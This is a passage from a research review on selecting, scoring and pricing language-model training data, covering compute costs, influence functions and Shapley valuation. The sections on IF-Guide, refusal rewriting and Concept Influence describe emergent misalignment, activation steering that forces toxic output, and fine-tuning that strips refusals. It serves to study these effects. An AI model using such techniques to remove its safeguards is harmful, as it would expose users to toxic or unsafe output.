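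Every method needs someone to choose a target set, and the scores depend on that choice. In most of the pretraining studies, the target set is related to the tests. OPUS uses text that resembles the benchmark questions, DAiSy's main experiment uses training questions from the benchmarks themselves, and two of DsDM's three target tasks are closely related to the benchmarks on which it gained most. This is reasonable for a developer who wants to specialize a model for a known use. For a general-purpose model, the developer has to weigh gains on the chosen tasks against possibly worse performance elsewhere that the benchmarks do not measure. DAiSy's loss on ordinary web text, for example, increased.

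The studies also differ in whether they count the compute used for scoring. DsDM's compute multiplier of 2 counts only training. By a rough estimate, calculating gradients for the whole pool with four small models took about three times as much compute as training the final 1.3-billion-parameter model, so the experiment used more compute than it saved. Engstrom and colleagues point out that the scoring models can stay small when the final model is large, and that developers can reuse the gradients. If the multiplier of 2 held for larger models, a single training run would save enough compute to offset the scoring at about 2.4 billion parameters.

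The compute figures for MATES include scoring, while the main results for OPUS compare equal numbers of training tokens. Wang, Ouyang and colleagues put the extra compute for OPUS at 4.7%. When Fan and Jaggi ran it on their 124-million-parameter model, each step took 4 to 7 times as long as an ordinary training step. The length of the training sequences probably explains part of the gap. Scoring 512 tokens adds little when a sequence has 24,576 tokens, as in the original GPT-2 Large runs, but much more when it has 2,048. MATES also added a lot of compute at this size, because the BERT model that scores the data is about as large as the model being trained. When Fan and Jaggi gave each method the same GPU time, both OPUS and MATES did worse than random selection. DAiSy still did better than random selection, although it took 13% to 51% longer to process the same number of tokens.

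## Evidence that cheaper selection does as well or better

Sceptics argue more broadly that a valuation score should beat both random selection and filters that need little compute, even when the compute spent on scoring is counted, as in Fan and Jaggi's comparison at equal GPU time. In several studies that made this comparison, gradient-based scores often failed to do so.

### Matched total cost

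A comparison at matched total cost charges each method for scoring the data as well as for training on it. Selection pays only if

cost of scoring + cost of training on selected data < cost of reaching the same quality on random data

Suppose a model needs 100 units of compute to reach a certain accuracy on random data and 50 units on selected data. Selection then saves compute only if scoring the data takes less than 50 units. If scoring takes 30 units, the total is 80, which is 20 less than training on random data. If scoring takes 80 units, the total is 130, which is 30 more. But if two training runs reuse the same 80 units of scoring, they use 180 units in total, compared with 200 for two runs on random data.

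The compute needed for scoring grows with the size of the whole pool, not with the part the developer keeps. Computing a gradient for a token takes about as much compute as training on it, and a forward pass, which only runs the model on the text, takes about a third as much. Suppose that training the final model once on the whole pool would take 100 units of compute and that the developer keeps the best tenth. Training then takes 10 units, but computing a gradient for every candidate with a model of the same size takes 100. The total of 110 is more than training on everything would take. With a scoring model one tenth the size, scoring takes 10 units and the total is 20, so a model trained on the selected tenth has to do as well as one trained on a random fifth, which takes the same compute.

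### Fine-tuning on a fixed compute budget

Yin and Rush (2024), in *Compute-Constrained Data Selection*, applied this test to fine-tuning. They fine-tuned more than 600 models on between 2.5% and 100% of a pool of about 271,000 instruction examples (95.7 million tokens). The models were mainly from Meta's Llama 2 family, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters.

The researchers chose the examples at random or with one of four scores. BM25, a word-matching formula, and an embedding model with 220 million parameters ranked examples by their similarity to sample questions from the target task. A perplexity method measured how badly a language model predicted each example. LESS compared gradients. The perplexity and LESS scores came from the 7-billion-parameter model, even when the final model was larger.

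The table shows the estimated cost of scoring the pool as a share of the cost of training the final model on the whole pool once:

| Method | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion | 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | almost 0 | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| Embeddings | 1% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Perplexity | 34% | 18% | 3% |
| LESS | 184% | 98% | 17% |

For the smallest model, scoring with LESS took nearly twice as much compute as training on every example in the pool. Yin and Rush scaled the LESS figure from running times its developers had published, so it reflects one implementation.

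Yin and Rush found that LESS gave the best results, followed by perplexity, when they counted only the compute for training. Once they also counted the compute for scoring examples, BM25 and embeddings did best for the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models on MMLU (multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects) and BBH (23 hard reasoning tasks). LESS and perplexity did better only when the 70-billion-parameter model trained on more than about 5% of the pool. LESS therefore chose better examples than BM25 and embeddings, but for the smaller models this did not make up for the compute it used for scoring.

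To estimate where the expensive scores start to pay, Yin and Rush fitted a curve to the results of each method:

P(k) = P₀ + (P̄ − P₀) × (1 − exp(−λ C(k) / C(D)))

P(k) is the accuracy after training on k examples, P₀ is the accuracy before fine-tuning, and P̄ is the highest accuracy the method can reach. C(k) is the compute needed to score the pool and train on the k examples, and C(D) is the compute needed to train on the whole pool. A method with a larger λ gains accuracy faster as compute increases. Extending the curves suggested that selecting by perplexity becomes worthwhile when the final model is about 5 times as large as the scoring model, and selecting by gradients when it is about 10 times as large.

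These ratios are rough. C(k) includes the compute used for scoring, so the formula predicts that scoring the pool improves the model even if no training follows. However, the results for the 70-billion-parameter model agree with the ratio of 10.

Yin and Rush also assume that every method reaches the same accuracy after one pass over the whole pool. But in the experiments reported for LESS, training on a selected 5% of a pool often gave better results than training on all of it. If a selected subset can beat the full pool, no amount of random data from that pool can match it, and the compute spent on scoring matters less.

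Gradients computed for one target task are also useful for others. On MMLU with the 7-billion-parameter model, LESS matched the best low-compute methods when the compute for scoring was spread over ten tasks, and beat them when it was spread over twenty. With the 13-billion-parameter model, it matched them at five tasks and beat them at ten.

### Selecting from millions of examples

Most studies of fine-tuning data choose about 10,000 examples from a pool of 100,000 to 200,000, but developers of widely used models often fine-tune on hundreds of thousands or millions. In *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested selection methods on a pool of 5.8 million examples and on a random sample of 200,000 from it. The pool contained the full versions of the datasets that developers cut down to train Tülu 2, a model with an openly documented fine-tuning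 recipe.

They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on 10,000 examples chosen separately for each of seven tasks. The average scores were:

| Method | From 200,000 examples | From 5.8 million |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 40.9 | 40.7 |
| Random, with equal shares from each source | 42.2 | 41.1 |
| LESS | 44.2 | not run |
| RDS+ | 46.4 | 50.5 |
| Embeddings (GTR model) | 42.1 | 46.4 |
| Embeddings (NV model) | 42.7 | 41.6 |
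| Instruction-following difficulty | 38.7 | 35.8 |
| Middle perplexity | 39.4 | 38.9 |
| Highest perplexity | 34.2 | 30.4 |

RDS+ needs only a forward pass. It compares the model's hidden states, the numbers it computes internally, for a candidate example with those for sample questions from the target task. On the small pool, LESS beat random selection by two points, and RDS+ beat random selection by four. Ivison and colleagues lacked the compute to run LESS on the large pool, because it computes gradients for all 5.8 million examples three times.

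The two perplexity methods and instruction-following difficulty, which measures how much a question helps the model predict its answer, do not use the target task. All three did worse than random selection, and worse still with the larger pool. A larger pool probably contains more of the odd text that a flawed score ranks highly.

About two thirds of RDS+'s advantage on the large pool came from two of the seven tasks. Accuracy on school mathematics problems rose from 16.5% with balanced random selection to 33.9% with RDS+, and the score on AlpacaEval, a test of chat answers, rose from 29.0 to 53.5. Each result, except those for random selection, comes from a single training run.

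When Ivison and colleagues chose one set of 326,000 examples for all seven tasks, RDS+ averaged 50.9, compared with 47.5 for balanced random selection and 49.5 for Tülu 2's hand-made mixture. Training on the full pool of 5.8 million examples gave 50.8, and RDS+ beat the full pool when they selected more than a million examples. This is some evidence against a shared ceiling, although the improvement over the full pool was small.

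RDS+ also needs compute to score the pool. Ivison and colleagues fine-tuned for two passes over the data, which takes about six times as much compute per example as scoring. If examples are of average length, scoring the whole pool and training on 10,000 selected examples takes about as much compute as training on nearly a million random ones. With 326,000 selected examples, the total is equivalent to training on about 1.3 million random ones. They found that RDS+ beat random selection at equal compute only when it selected about 326,000 examples or more, so selecting the usual 10,000 from a pool this large would not have been worth the compute.

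They repeated the test with the pool for Tülu 3, a later model. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on the 939,000 examples RDS+ chose scored 76.1, against 74.7 for balanced random selection and 73.3 for the official Tülu 3 mixture. When they replaced the questions from the seven tasks with Arena Hard, a collection of difficult user requests, as the target set, the score fell to 67.3, seven points below random selection. The same replacement had lowered the score by only half a point on the Tülu 2 pool.

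### Comparing methods in DATE-LM

Selection methods are hard to compare because papers use different data pools, training recipes and sampling tricks. DATE-LM, a benchmark by Jiao and colleagues, tests the methods with one procedure in data selection, toxicity filtering and factual tracing.

For pretraining, they started from a 1-billion-parameter model at two points in its training, after 10,000 and 30,000 steps. Each method selected 100,000 documents from FineWeb, with LAMBADA as the target set, and the model trained on them for another 200 steps. The table gives average accuracy on seven benchmarks, in percent, and the estimated compute relative to random selection:

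| Method | From step 10,000 | From step 30,000 | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 46.7 | 49.8 | 1× |
| BM25 | 47.5 | 50.3 | 1× |
| FineWeb-Edu classifier | 47.7 | 50.6 | 1.07× |
| MATES | 47.8 | 50.1 | 1.13× |
| Hidden-state similarity | 47.5 | 50.2 | 4.3× |
| Gradient similarity | 47.6 | 50.3 | 11× |

Gradient similarity used 11 times as much compute as BM25 and did about as well. All five methods beat random selection by 0.3 to 1.0 points, and they never differed by more than 0.5 points. At the earlier starting point, about two thirds of each method's gain came from one benchmark of yes-or-no questions.

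Even these small gains are probably overstated. Each method drew its documents with some randomness, and the table gives the result for the best of several settings. A developer would not know the best setting in advance, and with a bad one a method could do worse than random selection. However, the short runs may understate the value of methods such as MATES, which adapt to the model as it learns. Jiao and colleagues expect that advantage to show over longer training.

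Gradient scores did worse in fine-tuning. Jiao and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on examples from the Tülu 3 pool, chosen separately for MMLU, BBH and school mathematics. Averaged over the three tasks, random selection scored 61.8, gradient similarity 60.6 and LESS 61.2. Both gradient methods used 11 times as much compute as random selection. RDS+ scored 63.0 and used 6 times as much compute as random selection.

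In the toxicity task, a method has to find fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 harmless ones. Jiao and colleagues measured average precision, which is 1 when every unsafe example ranks above every harmless one. With an 8-billion-parameter model, LESS scored 0.63 and hidden-state similarity scored 0.99. WildGuard, a language model trained to detect unsafe text, scored 0.83.

They then added safe refusals of toxic requests to the harmless data. LESS fell to 0.37 and hidden-state similarity to 0.59, while WildGuard stayed at 0.82. Refusals share their topic and much of their style with the unsafe answers, and the attribution methods misclassified many refusals as unsafe.

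Attribution did better on factual tracing, the search for the training passages that taught the model a fact. Such passages usually contain the same words as the fact, so word matching finds them easily. Jiao and colleagues therefore changed names in the training passages, for example from Microsoft to Google, so that the model learned a false fact and the words no longer matched.

Gradient similarity placed 49% to 63% of the supporting passages in its top 50 results, depending on the model, compared with 24% to 31% for BM25. Hidden-state similarity placed 38% to 63%, and nearly tied with gradient similarity for the largest model. Gradient scores were therefore most useful for finding the sources of what a model had already learned, and least useful for choosing what to train on next.

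### How open corpora choose their text

Xu, Hao and colleagues (2026) write in their survey, *Data Strategies for Large Language Models*, that rules and separate scoring models are still the standard way to build large open pretraining corpora because they cost less at that scale.

Developers usually begin filtering training data with simple rules. A rule might drop documents with fewer than 50 or more than 100,000 words, or documents in which more than 30% of the lines are duplicates. Developers then remove exact and near-duplicate documents. The open corpora RefinedWeb and Dolma both combine such rules with deduplication.

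Next, a small classifier scores the remaining documents. DataComp-LM trained its classifier to tell carefully chosen text from ordinary web pages, while FineWeb-Edu used one trained to imitate a large language model's ratings of educational value. Finally, developers may tune the mixture, which is the share of training text from each source or topic. RegMix, for example, trains small models on many mixtures, fits a formula that predicts performance from the mixture, and uses the mixture with the best predicted performance for the full run. In the last phase of pretraining, developers commonly switch to their highest-quality text.

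The survey covers eight pretraining methods that score individual documents by gradients or curvature, including DsDM and OPUS. But the large open corpora it describes were built using rules and classifiers. Commercial laboratories do not publish all their recipes, so their practice may differ.

Writing style can mislead quality classifiers. Xu and colleagues report that rewriting documents in the style of Wikipedia reversed the FineWeb-Edu classifier's decision for about 7% of them. In another study, selecting text for its writing style lowered perplexity but hardly improved results on downstream tasks.

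### Ranking websites by their links

Some selection signals take little compute and do not require reading the text. *Hubs or Fringes* (Badoni, Chen and Wang, 2026) presents WebGraphMix, which selects pretraining data using the links between websites. It measures how central each site is in a public graph of 13.9 million sites and 439.6 million links, and gives every document its site's score.

The most effective measure was betweenness centrality, which is high for sites that lie on many of the shortest paths between other sites:

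c(v) = Σ σ(s, t | v) / σ(s, t)

The sum runs over pairs of other sites s and t. σ(s, t) is the number of shortest paths from s to t, and σ(s, t | v) is the number of those that pass through v. If a pair has two shortest paths and one of them passes through v, the pair adds one half to v's score. Facebook and Wikipedia score high, and small personal or business sites score low.

Badoni and colleagues trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on 28 billion tokens and tested them on 23 tasks:

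| Selection method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random selection | 39.8% |
| WebGraphMix | 41.4% |
| Quality classifier | 42.3% |
| Tuned mixture of topics and formats, with the classifier | 43.4% |
| WebGraphMix with the classifier | 43.8% |

WebGraphMix took half of its text from the most central sites and half from the least central. Selecting only central or only peripheral sites gave at most 40.5%. Badoni and colleagues suggest that models learn different things from the two groups, since peripheral sites helped most with factual knowledge and central sites with some kinds of reasoning.

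Centrality alone did worse than the classifier, but combining the two beat either one, so the links provide information that the classifier doesn't. The combination also slightly beat a tuned mixture that required training 512 small models. The gains were much smaller at 400 million parameters, where the best centrality mixture beat random selection by only 0.1 points.

Badoni and colleagues report that computing the centrality scores took under 9 GPU-hours in total, but their running times, under 3 hours on one GPU for one measure and under 6 hours on four GPUs for the other, allow for up to 27. Either figure is tiny compared with the compute needed to score a web corpus by gradients. They did not compare WebGraphMix with any influence-based method, so the experiment shows that signals requiring little compute can improve on a quality classifier, but not that they beat valuation scores.

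### Reusing a small model's scores for a larger one

Supporters of valuation scores answer the objection about compute by noting, as Engstrom and colleagues did, that a small model can score data for a much larger one. This works only if the same data help models of both sizes.

Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, tested whether training data affects small and large language models similarly, using models of about 40 million to 760 million parameters. They trained a model of each size on each of ten datasets, including Wikipedia, scientific papers and data chosen by DsDM, and measured its loss on six test sets. Datasets that gave a 57-million-parameter model a low loss generally did the same for the 760-million-parameter model, although the smaller model took 175 times less compute to train. For the smallest models, which took 370 times less, the agreement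 weakened on two question-answering tests, SQuAD and TriviaQA.

The small models could be informative about a task without being good at it. On HellaSwag and COPA, two tests of everyday reasoning, some of them answered no better than chance, but their losses still rose and fell with the large model's.

These ten datasets differ greatly, and agreement on whether Wikipedia or scientific papers make better training data does not guarantee agreement on which individual web pages to keep. Khaddaj and colleagues tested this more directly by using DsDM to choose data for the 760-million-parameter model from a pool of 160 billion tokens. They varied the size of the scoring model from 125 million parameters upward. At every size, the selected data gave much better results than random data on both LAMBADA and SQuAD. The benefit began to shrink once training the scoring model used about a quarter as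 much compute as training the final model.

In a separate test with image classifiers, scores from much smaller networks predicted a large network's behaviour almost as well as the large network's own scores did. For one dataset, the correlation between predicted and actual results fell only from 0.21 to 0.19 when the scoring network was 1,000 times smaller, though both correlations are low.

Khaddaj and colleagues' estimates show that whether selection saves compute depends heavily on the size of the final model. Training one 125-million-parameter model and scoring the pool with it takes about six times as much compute as training the 760-million-parameter model, but only about 5.5% as much as training an 8-billion-parameter model. Selection would therefore save compute for the 760-million-parameter model only with a compute multiplier above 7, while a multiplier of 1.06 would be enough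 for the 8-billion-parameter model. About 70% of the scoring compute goes to TRAK's random projection, and a more efficient projection such as LoGra's could greatly reduce it.

This calculation assumes that a 125-million-parameter model can still choose good data for a model 64 times its size. If the scoring model needed a quarter of the final model's training compute, it would have about 4 billion parameters. Training it and scoring the pool would take about twice as much compute as training the final model, so selection would need a multiplier of about 3 to break even. Khaddaj and colleagues did not train any language model larger than 760 million parameters, so their experiments cannot show which case applies.

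In Yin and Rush's fine-tuning experiments, gradient scores from a 7-billion-parameter model helped choose data for a model ten times as large. Ivison and colleagues found that RDS+ selected data well with smaller models, even ones from other families, and that using models larger than the one being trained gave no further improvement.

Developers can also reuse signals that take little compute, such as a classifier's rating or a website's centrality, to select data for a final model of any size. These signals do not depend on the model that will train on the data, so developers don't need to choose or train a scoring model.

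## Using the scores to explain models and to pay for data

A quality classifier or a website's centrality can help a developer choose training text, but neither can show which text led to a particular behaviour in a model. Some researchers think finding that text is the main reason to compute influence scores. Others want to use valuation scores to pay the people whose data a model learned from. Either use could justify scoring data even if training on the highest-scoring documents works no better than selection methods that need less compute.

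### From a ranking to a reusable property

Matlin and colleagues argue that a ranking of documents is useful only for the run that produced it. It covers one corpus and one model at one stage of training, so it can't be used to judge documents in a new corpus. But if the top documents share a property, a developer can look for that property in any corpus. The pages that DsDM selected for SQuAD, for example, often contained questions or definitions. A developer who confirmed that such text teaches reading comprehension could train a small classifier to find it in next year's web pages, without computing any gradients.

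Several properties can explain the same ranking of documents. They may score highly because of how they organize an argument, which website they came from, or which words they share with the test questions. Matlin and colleagues therefore treat each explanation as a guess, to be tested by changing the training data. They add that even a successful change does not prove the guess right, because the new data may have helped for another reason.

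Their paper reports no new experiments, but it sets out a trial that others could run:

1. Train a model with 410 million or 1 billion parameters on 10 billion tokens, and score the training text for a target ability such as school mathematics.
2. Compare the highest-scoring text with the lowest-scoring, propose properties that might explain the difference, and screen them with small experiments.
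3. Build a classifier or filter that detects the surviving property without gradients.
4. Use it to choose 10 billion tokens from a separate pool of 20 billion, and train a new 1-billion-parameter model on them from scratch.
5. Train rival models on text chosen by perplexity, quality classifiers, embedding similarity or an adjusted mixture of sources.

Every model gets the same total compute, so the competing methods use the equivalent of the first three steps' compute for extra training tokens or for their own tuning. Each method gets at least three runs with different random seeds. The new property passes if it beats the best competing method on unseen tests of the target ability without lowering accuracy on other tests by more than about half a percentage point. Failure on two target abilities would refute the position of Matlin and colleagues for models of that size.

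This standard is strict because it judges explanations by whether they improve training. An explanation that fails it might still help someone audit a model for bias or safety problems, but it would not support the claim that attribution should steer pretraining.

### Finding the text that makes a model toxic

Matlin and colleagues take their worked example from *IF-GUIDE* (Coalson, Bae and colleagues, 2025), which used influence functions to trace toxic language to its sources. Coalson and colleagues trained Pythia-160M, a language model with 160 million parameters, on a billion tokens of web text. They then averaged the gradients of toxic completions from a public collection and used EK-FAC to score every training document against that average.

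The first intervention was to delete the highest-scoring documents and train a new model on the rest. Deleting up to 10% of the documents reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Deleting half reduced it by 33%, but also made the model noticeably worse at ordinary language, raising perplexity by 21% and cutting accuracy on LAMBADA by 13%.

One reason was that influential documents were full of common tokens, such as punctuation and "the", which appear in toxic and harmless text alike. Coalson and colleagues therefore subtracted the average gradient of harmless completions from that of toxic ones. They also scored each token separately, because a long harmless document may contain one toxic sentence:

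score of a token = (g_toxic − g_harmless)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(token)

Here g_toxic and g_harmless are the average loss gradients of the two kinds of completion. A high score means that learning to predict this token makes toxic completions more likely relative to harmless ones.

Simply taking the highest-scoring tokens did not work either. Coalson and colleagues kept tokens above the 99th percentile, prioritized documents with many of them, and included the adjacent tokens as context. They stopped after selecting 2% of all tokens.

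They did not delete these tokens. They left them in the text and reversed the training signal, so that training lowered the probability of each selected token and raised the probability of all the others:

loss = −Σ log p(ordinary tokens) + Σ log p(selected tokens)

The table shows the results for a Pythia model with 1 billion parameters. The second column gives the share of prompts for which at least one of 25 completions was toxic.

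| Method | Prompts with a toxic completion | Perplexity | LAMBADA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 59.1% | 18.7 | 50.9% |
| Filtering out text that a toxicity classifier flags | 35.7% | 18.6 | 49.1% |
| DPO (fine-tuning on human preferences) | 43.3% | 19.1 | 54.4% |
| RAD (steering the model as it writes) | 13.8% | not reported | 52.2% |
| IF-Guide | 6.5% | 22.2 | 46.4% |

For the 160-million-parameter model, the improvement over deletion was large. The share of prompts with a toxic completion fell from 56.0% to 5.4%, and perplexity rose by less than 4%. Perplexity rose more for the larger models, by 19% for the 1-billion-parameter Pythia and by 29% for a Llama model of similar size, which is comparable to the damage from deleting half the documents. Coalson and colleagues attribute these larger increases to the small training set and expect them to shrink with more data.

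Their fine-tuning results suggest an approach that needs less compute. They applied the same loss to pretrained models for up to 800 million more tokens. The share of prompts with toxic completions fell by a factor of 3.9 to 8.3, while perplexity rose by at most 0.5%.

It is hard to tell how much of IF-Guide's success comes from the influence scores. The filters in the table remove toxic text, while IF-Guide penalizes the model for predicting it, and the penalty may matter more than how the tokens were chosen. A fairer test of the scores would apply the same penalty to tokens picked by a toxicity classifier that takes little compute. Matlin and colleagues also note that the experiment reused the same tokens from the same corpus for every model, so it does not show that the method would work on new text or beat a token classifier once the compute used for scoring is included.

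Scoring a billion tokens with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model takes 145 hours on an Nvidia H100 GPU. Using Pythia-160M with batching and lower precision reduces this to 7.5 hours. The choice of scoring model made little difference to the results.

Coalson and colleagues also measured the probability of toxic words at each layer of the trained models. In the ordinary model and the DPO model, it began to rise around the tenth layer, and DPO reduced it slightly only in the last three layers. In the IF-Guide model, it stayed below 0.4% in every layer. However, when they pushed that model's final-layer activity in one direction, every prompt produced a toxic completion. This suggests that the model had learned toxic language and avoided it at least partly by suppressing it.

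### Deleting, upweighting and rewriting the same examples

IF-Guide worked by changing what the influential text taught the model. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea more directly by applying different interventions to the same examples. It studied abstention, or declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer, in four open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters.

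For each model, they used EK-FAC to rank the fine-tuning examples by their influence on abstention. They selected the top and bottom 2.5%, calling the two groups "helpful" and "harmful" according to their predicted effect. In separate runs, they deleted the selected examples, doubled their weight, or replaced their answers with ones that either abstained or did not. Each time, they fine-tuned the model again from the same starting point, with the data in the same order.

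Deleting or upweighting examples had weak, unstable effects and sometimes moved abstention in the wrong direction. Trying other weights did not produce a consistent pattern. Rewriting their answers moved abstention in the intended direction in all four models, and by much more than rewriting randomly chosen examples did.

Luo and colleagues repeated the comparison for refusals of unsafe requests, using OLMo2-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. The table averages their scores on five tests of this behavior. The model fine-tuned on unchanged data averaged 0.805.

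| Change to the selected examples | "Helpful" examples | "Harmful" examples | Random examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers rewritten as refusals | 0.849 | 0.818 | 0.797 |
| Answers rewritten to comply | 0.455 | 0.549 | 0.549 |
| Weight doubled | 0.786 | 0.800 | 0.799 |
| Deleted | 0.792 | 0.798 | 0.772 |

Doubling the weight of the "helpful" examples lowered the average slightly, so the influence scores did not predict the effect of reweighting. Rewriting those examples as refusals raised the average by more than four points, while rewriting random examples did not raise it.

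The last column also shows that the choice of examples explains only part of the effect. Rewriting random answers to comply lowered the average by 26 points, as much as rewriting the "harmful" group did. The gains also came with a worse score on XSTest, which checks whether a model wrongly refuses harmless requests that sound dangerous. The score fell from 0.516 to 0.252 when Luo and colleagues turned the "helpful" examples into refusals.

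These results support using influence scores to find good examples to intervene on, but not to predict what deleting or upweighting them would do. Luo and colleagues compared the influence ranking with a simpler method, which selected questions classified as unanswerable from the model's internal activity. The simpler method worked about as well for discouraging abstention but much worse for encouraging it, probably because many of the examples it selected already had abstaining answers.

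### Scoring data against an internal concept

Both studies measured a behaviour through sample completions. This can mislead, because the top-scoring training examples may match a sample's wording or topic rather than the behaviour it illustrates. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) proposes scoring examples against the model's internal representation of a concept instead.

Their method relies on the finding that some traits correspond to directions in a model's hidden states, also called activations. If v is the direction for the trait "evil" and a(x) is the activation on a text x, then

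f(x) = v · a(x)

measures how strongly the text activates the trait. Concept Influence replaces the gradient of the test loss with the gradient of f and keeps the rest of the influence formula.

Kowal and colleagues illustrate the difference between ordinary influence functions and Concept Influence with a fine-tuned model that answered a question about revenge with advice on weapons. The answer also mentioned identity checks, privacy and free speech. When they grouped the training data by topic, ordinary influence functions pointed to legal terms, tax relief and cooking. Concept Influence pointed to criminality, conspiracy theories and historical oppression, mostly in training examples that the researchers had deliberately made harmful.

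They then tested the rankings by retraining. They mixed harmless examples with an equal number of bad ones, such as dangerous medical advice or insecure code. Fine-tuning on such narrow data can make a model behave badly on unrelated questions, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Removing the examples that Concept Influence ranked highest reduced this effect more than removing those chosen by ordinary influence functions. Training on only the top 10% to 20% could make the model behave worse than training on the whole mixture.

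Concept Influence was no faster than ordinary influence functions, taking 1,170 seconds to score 1,000 examples compared with 1,161, not counting the time to estimate the Hessian. Kowal and colleagues therefore derived simpler scores from the same formula. The simplest, the vector filter, is the dot product of v with the activation on the training example. It took 57 seconds, but it sometimes failed completely on mathematics problems with deliberate mistakes, where the training data looked nothing like the behaviour under test.

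On real data, the vector filter did best. Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2-7B on OpenAssistant, a public collection of conversations written by volunteers. Training on the full dataset raised the model's score for following instructions from 38 to 67, but also raised its "evil" score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Training on the 5% that the vector filter ranked safest gave the same instruction-following score and an "evil" score of 0.8. The vector filter does not estimate what training on an example would do, so this result is stronger evidence for explaining a model through its internal concepts than for influence functions.

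### Why data markets like the Shapley value

Payments for data need to seem fair to the people involved, and the Shapley axioms resemble rules that many would accept, such as equal pay for interchangeable data and nothing for useless data. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) uses the Shapley value for this reason. It treats each data source as a player, retrains a small stand-in model on combinations of sources, and averages each source's contribution over 64 random orders. With 20 sources, this takes at most 1,280 evaluations instead of the roughly one million needed to test every combination.

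The Shapley axioms determine how to divide a sum but not how large the sum should be. *Market Design for AI* (2026) argues that work on Data Shapley and influence functions studies fair credit for a fixed dataset, whereas a market also has to give people a reason to produce new data. A payment scheme could divide this year's revenue fairly and still pay too little to fund next year's journalism. For generative music, *What's a Credit Worth?* (2026) proposes basing the form of each creator's contract on how accurately the platform can trace its output to that creator's catalogue.

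Tamine, Vono and colleagues (2026), in *An Asymptotic Analysis of the Shapley Value for Dataset Valuation*, asked what happens to one owner's value as many others join the market. Under their assumptions, the Shapley value of owner i among I owners is approximately

nᵢ × cᵢ × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(I − 1)) / (I × n̄)

where nᵢ is the size of the owner's dataset and n̄ is the average size. The signal cᵢ measures how much the dataset differs from the others in a direction that matters to the utility. A dataset that pulls the model in a useful direction has a positive signal, and one that pulls it the other way has a negative signal. Taken literally as a price, a negative value would mean that the owner owes money.

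The formula also implies that the same dataset's value is about 38 times smaller with 1,000 owners than with 10. Estimates therefore need to become more precise as the market grows, or their errors will exceed the values. Tamine and colleagues' guarantee for sampling random orders requires the number of orders to grow faster than (I / log I)². Errors in their simulation were smaller than the guarantee suggests, but an estimate from 64 orders suits a handful of suppliers better than thousands.

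Their main assumption, that utility depends only on the average character of the pooled data, fits language models poorly. It implies that doubling every dataset would add nothing, but language models improve with more text.

### How the choice of utility function changes the price

The Shapley value is unique only for a given utility function. Diehl and Wilson (2025) point out in *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable* that many utility functions are equally defensible and lead to different payments.

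Suppose companies A and B supply data for a model that predicts house prices, and they have $99,000 to share. The model's mean squared error is 100 with no data, 100 with B's data alone, 16 with A's alone and 1 with both. B's data lowers the error by 0 if it is added first and by 15 if it is added second. The average is 7.5, out of a total reduction of 99, so B's share is $7,500.

The square root of the error is an equally common measure, and it ranks every model in the same order. The four errors become 10, 10, 4 and 1. B's data now lowers the error by 0 or 3, an average of 1.5 out of a total reduction of 9, so B's share rises to $16,500 even though the models are the same.

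Diehl and Wilson identify two other arbitrary choices. The first is how to treat very small subsets, on which training may make no sense. For instance, a simple regression with 100 variables has no unique solution for fewer than 100 records. In a dataset of 1,000 records, subsets that small carry a tenth of the Shapley value's total weight, so this choice matters. The second is how to weigh false alarms against missed cases in a classifier.

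They measured the effects on five small datasets. On a credit dataset, the median person's payment could change by about five times the average payment depending on how small subsets were treated, and some payments changed by as much as 15 times the average. The Banzhaf value was less sensitive to this choice because it gives small subsets little weight, but it was about as sensitive to the other two choices.

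Algorithms can search for the utility function most favourable to a chosen group with little extra computation. A dishonest valuer could run such a search and then defend the result as standard practice. Even an honest valuer has no principled reason to prefer one reasonable utility function to another.

Their datasets were small tables rather than text. Whoever values data for a language model has even more freedom, because they have to decide which of the model's many uses count and how much each one matters. Sun and colleagues call designing a reasonable utility function for generative models a significant challenge.

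### Owners who misreport

In some arrangements, the data owners can also manipulate the values. In federated learning, several organizations train a shared model without revealing their data. Each trains on its own records and sends only the results to a central server. Computing Shapley values requires them to repeat the training with different parts of the data, and the server cannot check which records they actually use.

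*Data Overvaluation Attack and Truthful Data Valuation in Federated Learning* (Zheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025) shows how a data owner can inflate its Shapley value. The value rises when models trained on a large part of the owner's data perform well, and when models trained on only a small part perform badly. The attacker therefore secretly uses all its data in the first kind of run and corrupts its data in the second. The final model stays the same, but the attacker appears to have contributed more.

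Across seven tasks with three owners each, the attack raised the attacker's Shapley value by an average of 77%, on a scale that treats rises and falls symmetrically. The attacker's leave-one-out value rose by 97%. The attack also distorted the choice of data, so models trained on the pieces with the highest Shapley values did about 5% worse than they would have with honest reports.

Zheng and colleagues propose a variant called Truth-Shapley, which compares only models trained on combinations of the owners' complete datasets. It then divides each owner's total among that owner's pieces of data. An owner that believes its full dataset is the best it can offer has nothing extra to add in these runs and no reason to spoil them. The attack had no effect on Truth-Shapley in their experiments, and without an attack the new values were nearly as good for choosing data.

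A server that holds all the data can prevent the attack by doing the retraining itself. The developer of a language model trained on web text usually holds all the data. The developer also chooses the utility function and runs the scoring, which leaves the data owners little control. The greater risk in that case is that the developer lowers the scores, as Keating and colleagues did.

### Documenting how someone computed the values

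Naggita and LaChance (2025), in *A Case for Data Valuation Transparency via DValCards*, tested whether routine data preparation changes the values. They removed entries from nine tabular datasets, filled the gaps using each of 12 common methods, and recomputed the values. The rankings changed significantly between any two methods. On data from a survey about contraceptive use, two ways of filling the gaps produced Shapley rankings with a correlation of only 0.32.

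The values could also penalize people for being unusual. In the contraceptive survey, the few people with many children tended to have lower Shapley values. In a German credit dataset, removing the records with the lowest Shapley values worsened the balance between women and men. Naggita and LaChance conclude that the scores are unsuitable as prices on their own, partly because a buyer could change how the data is prepared to push prices down. Sellers also have to hand over their data before they learn what it is worth.

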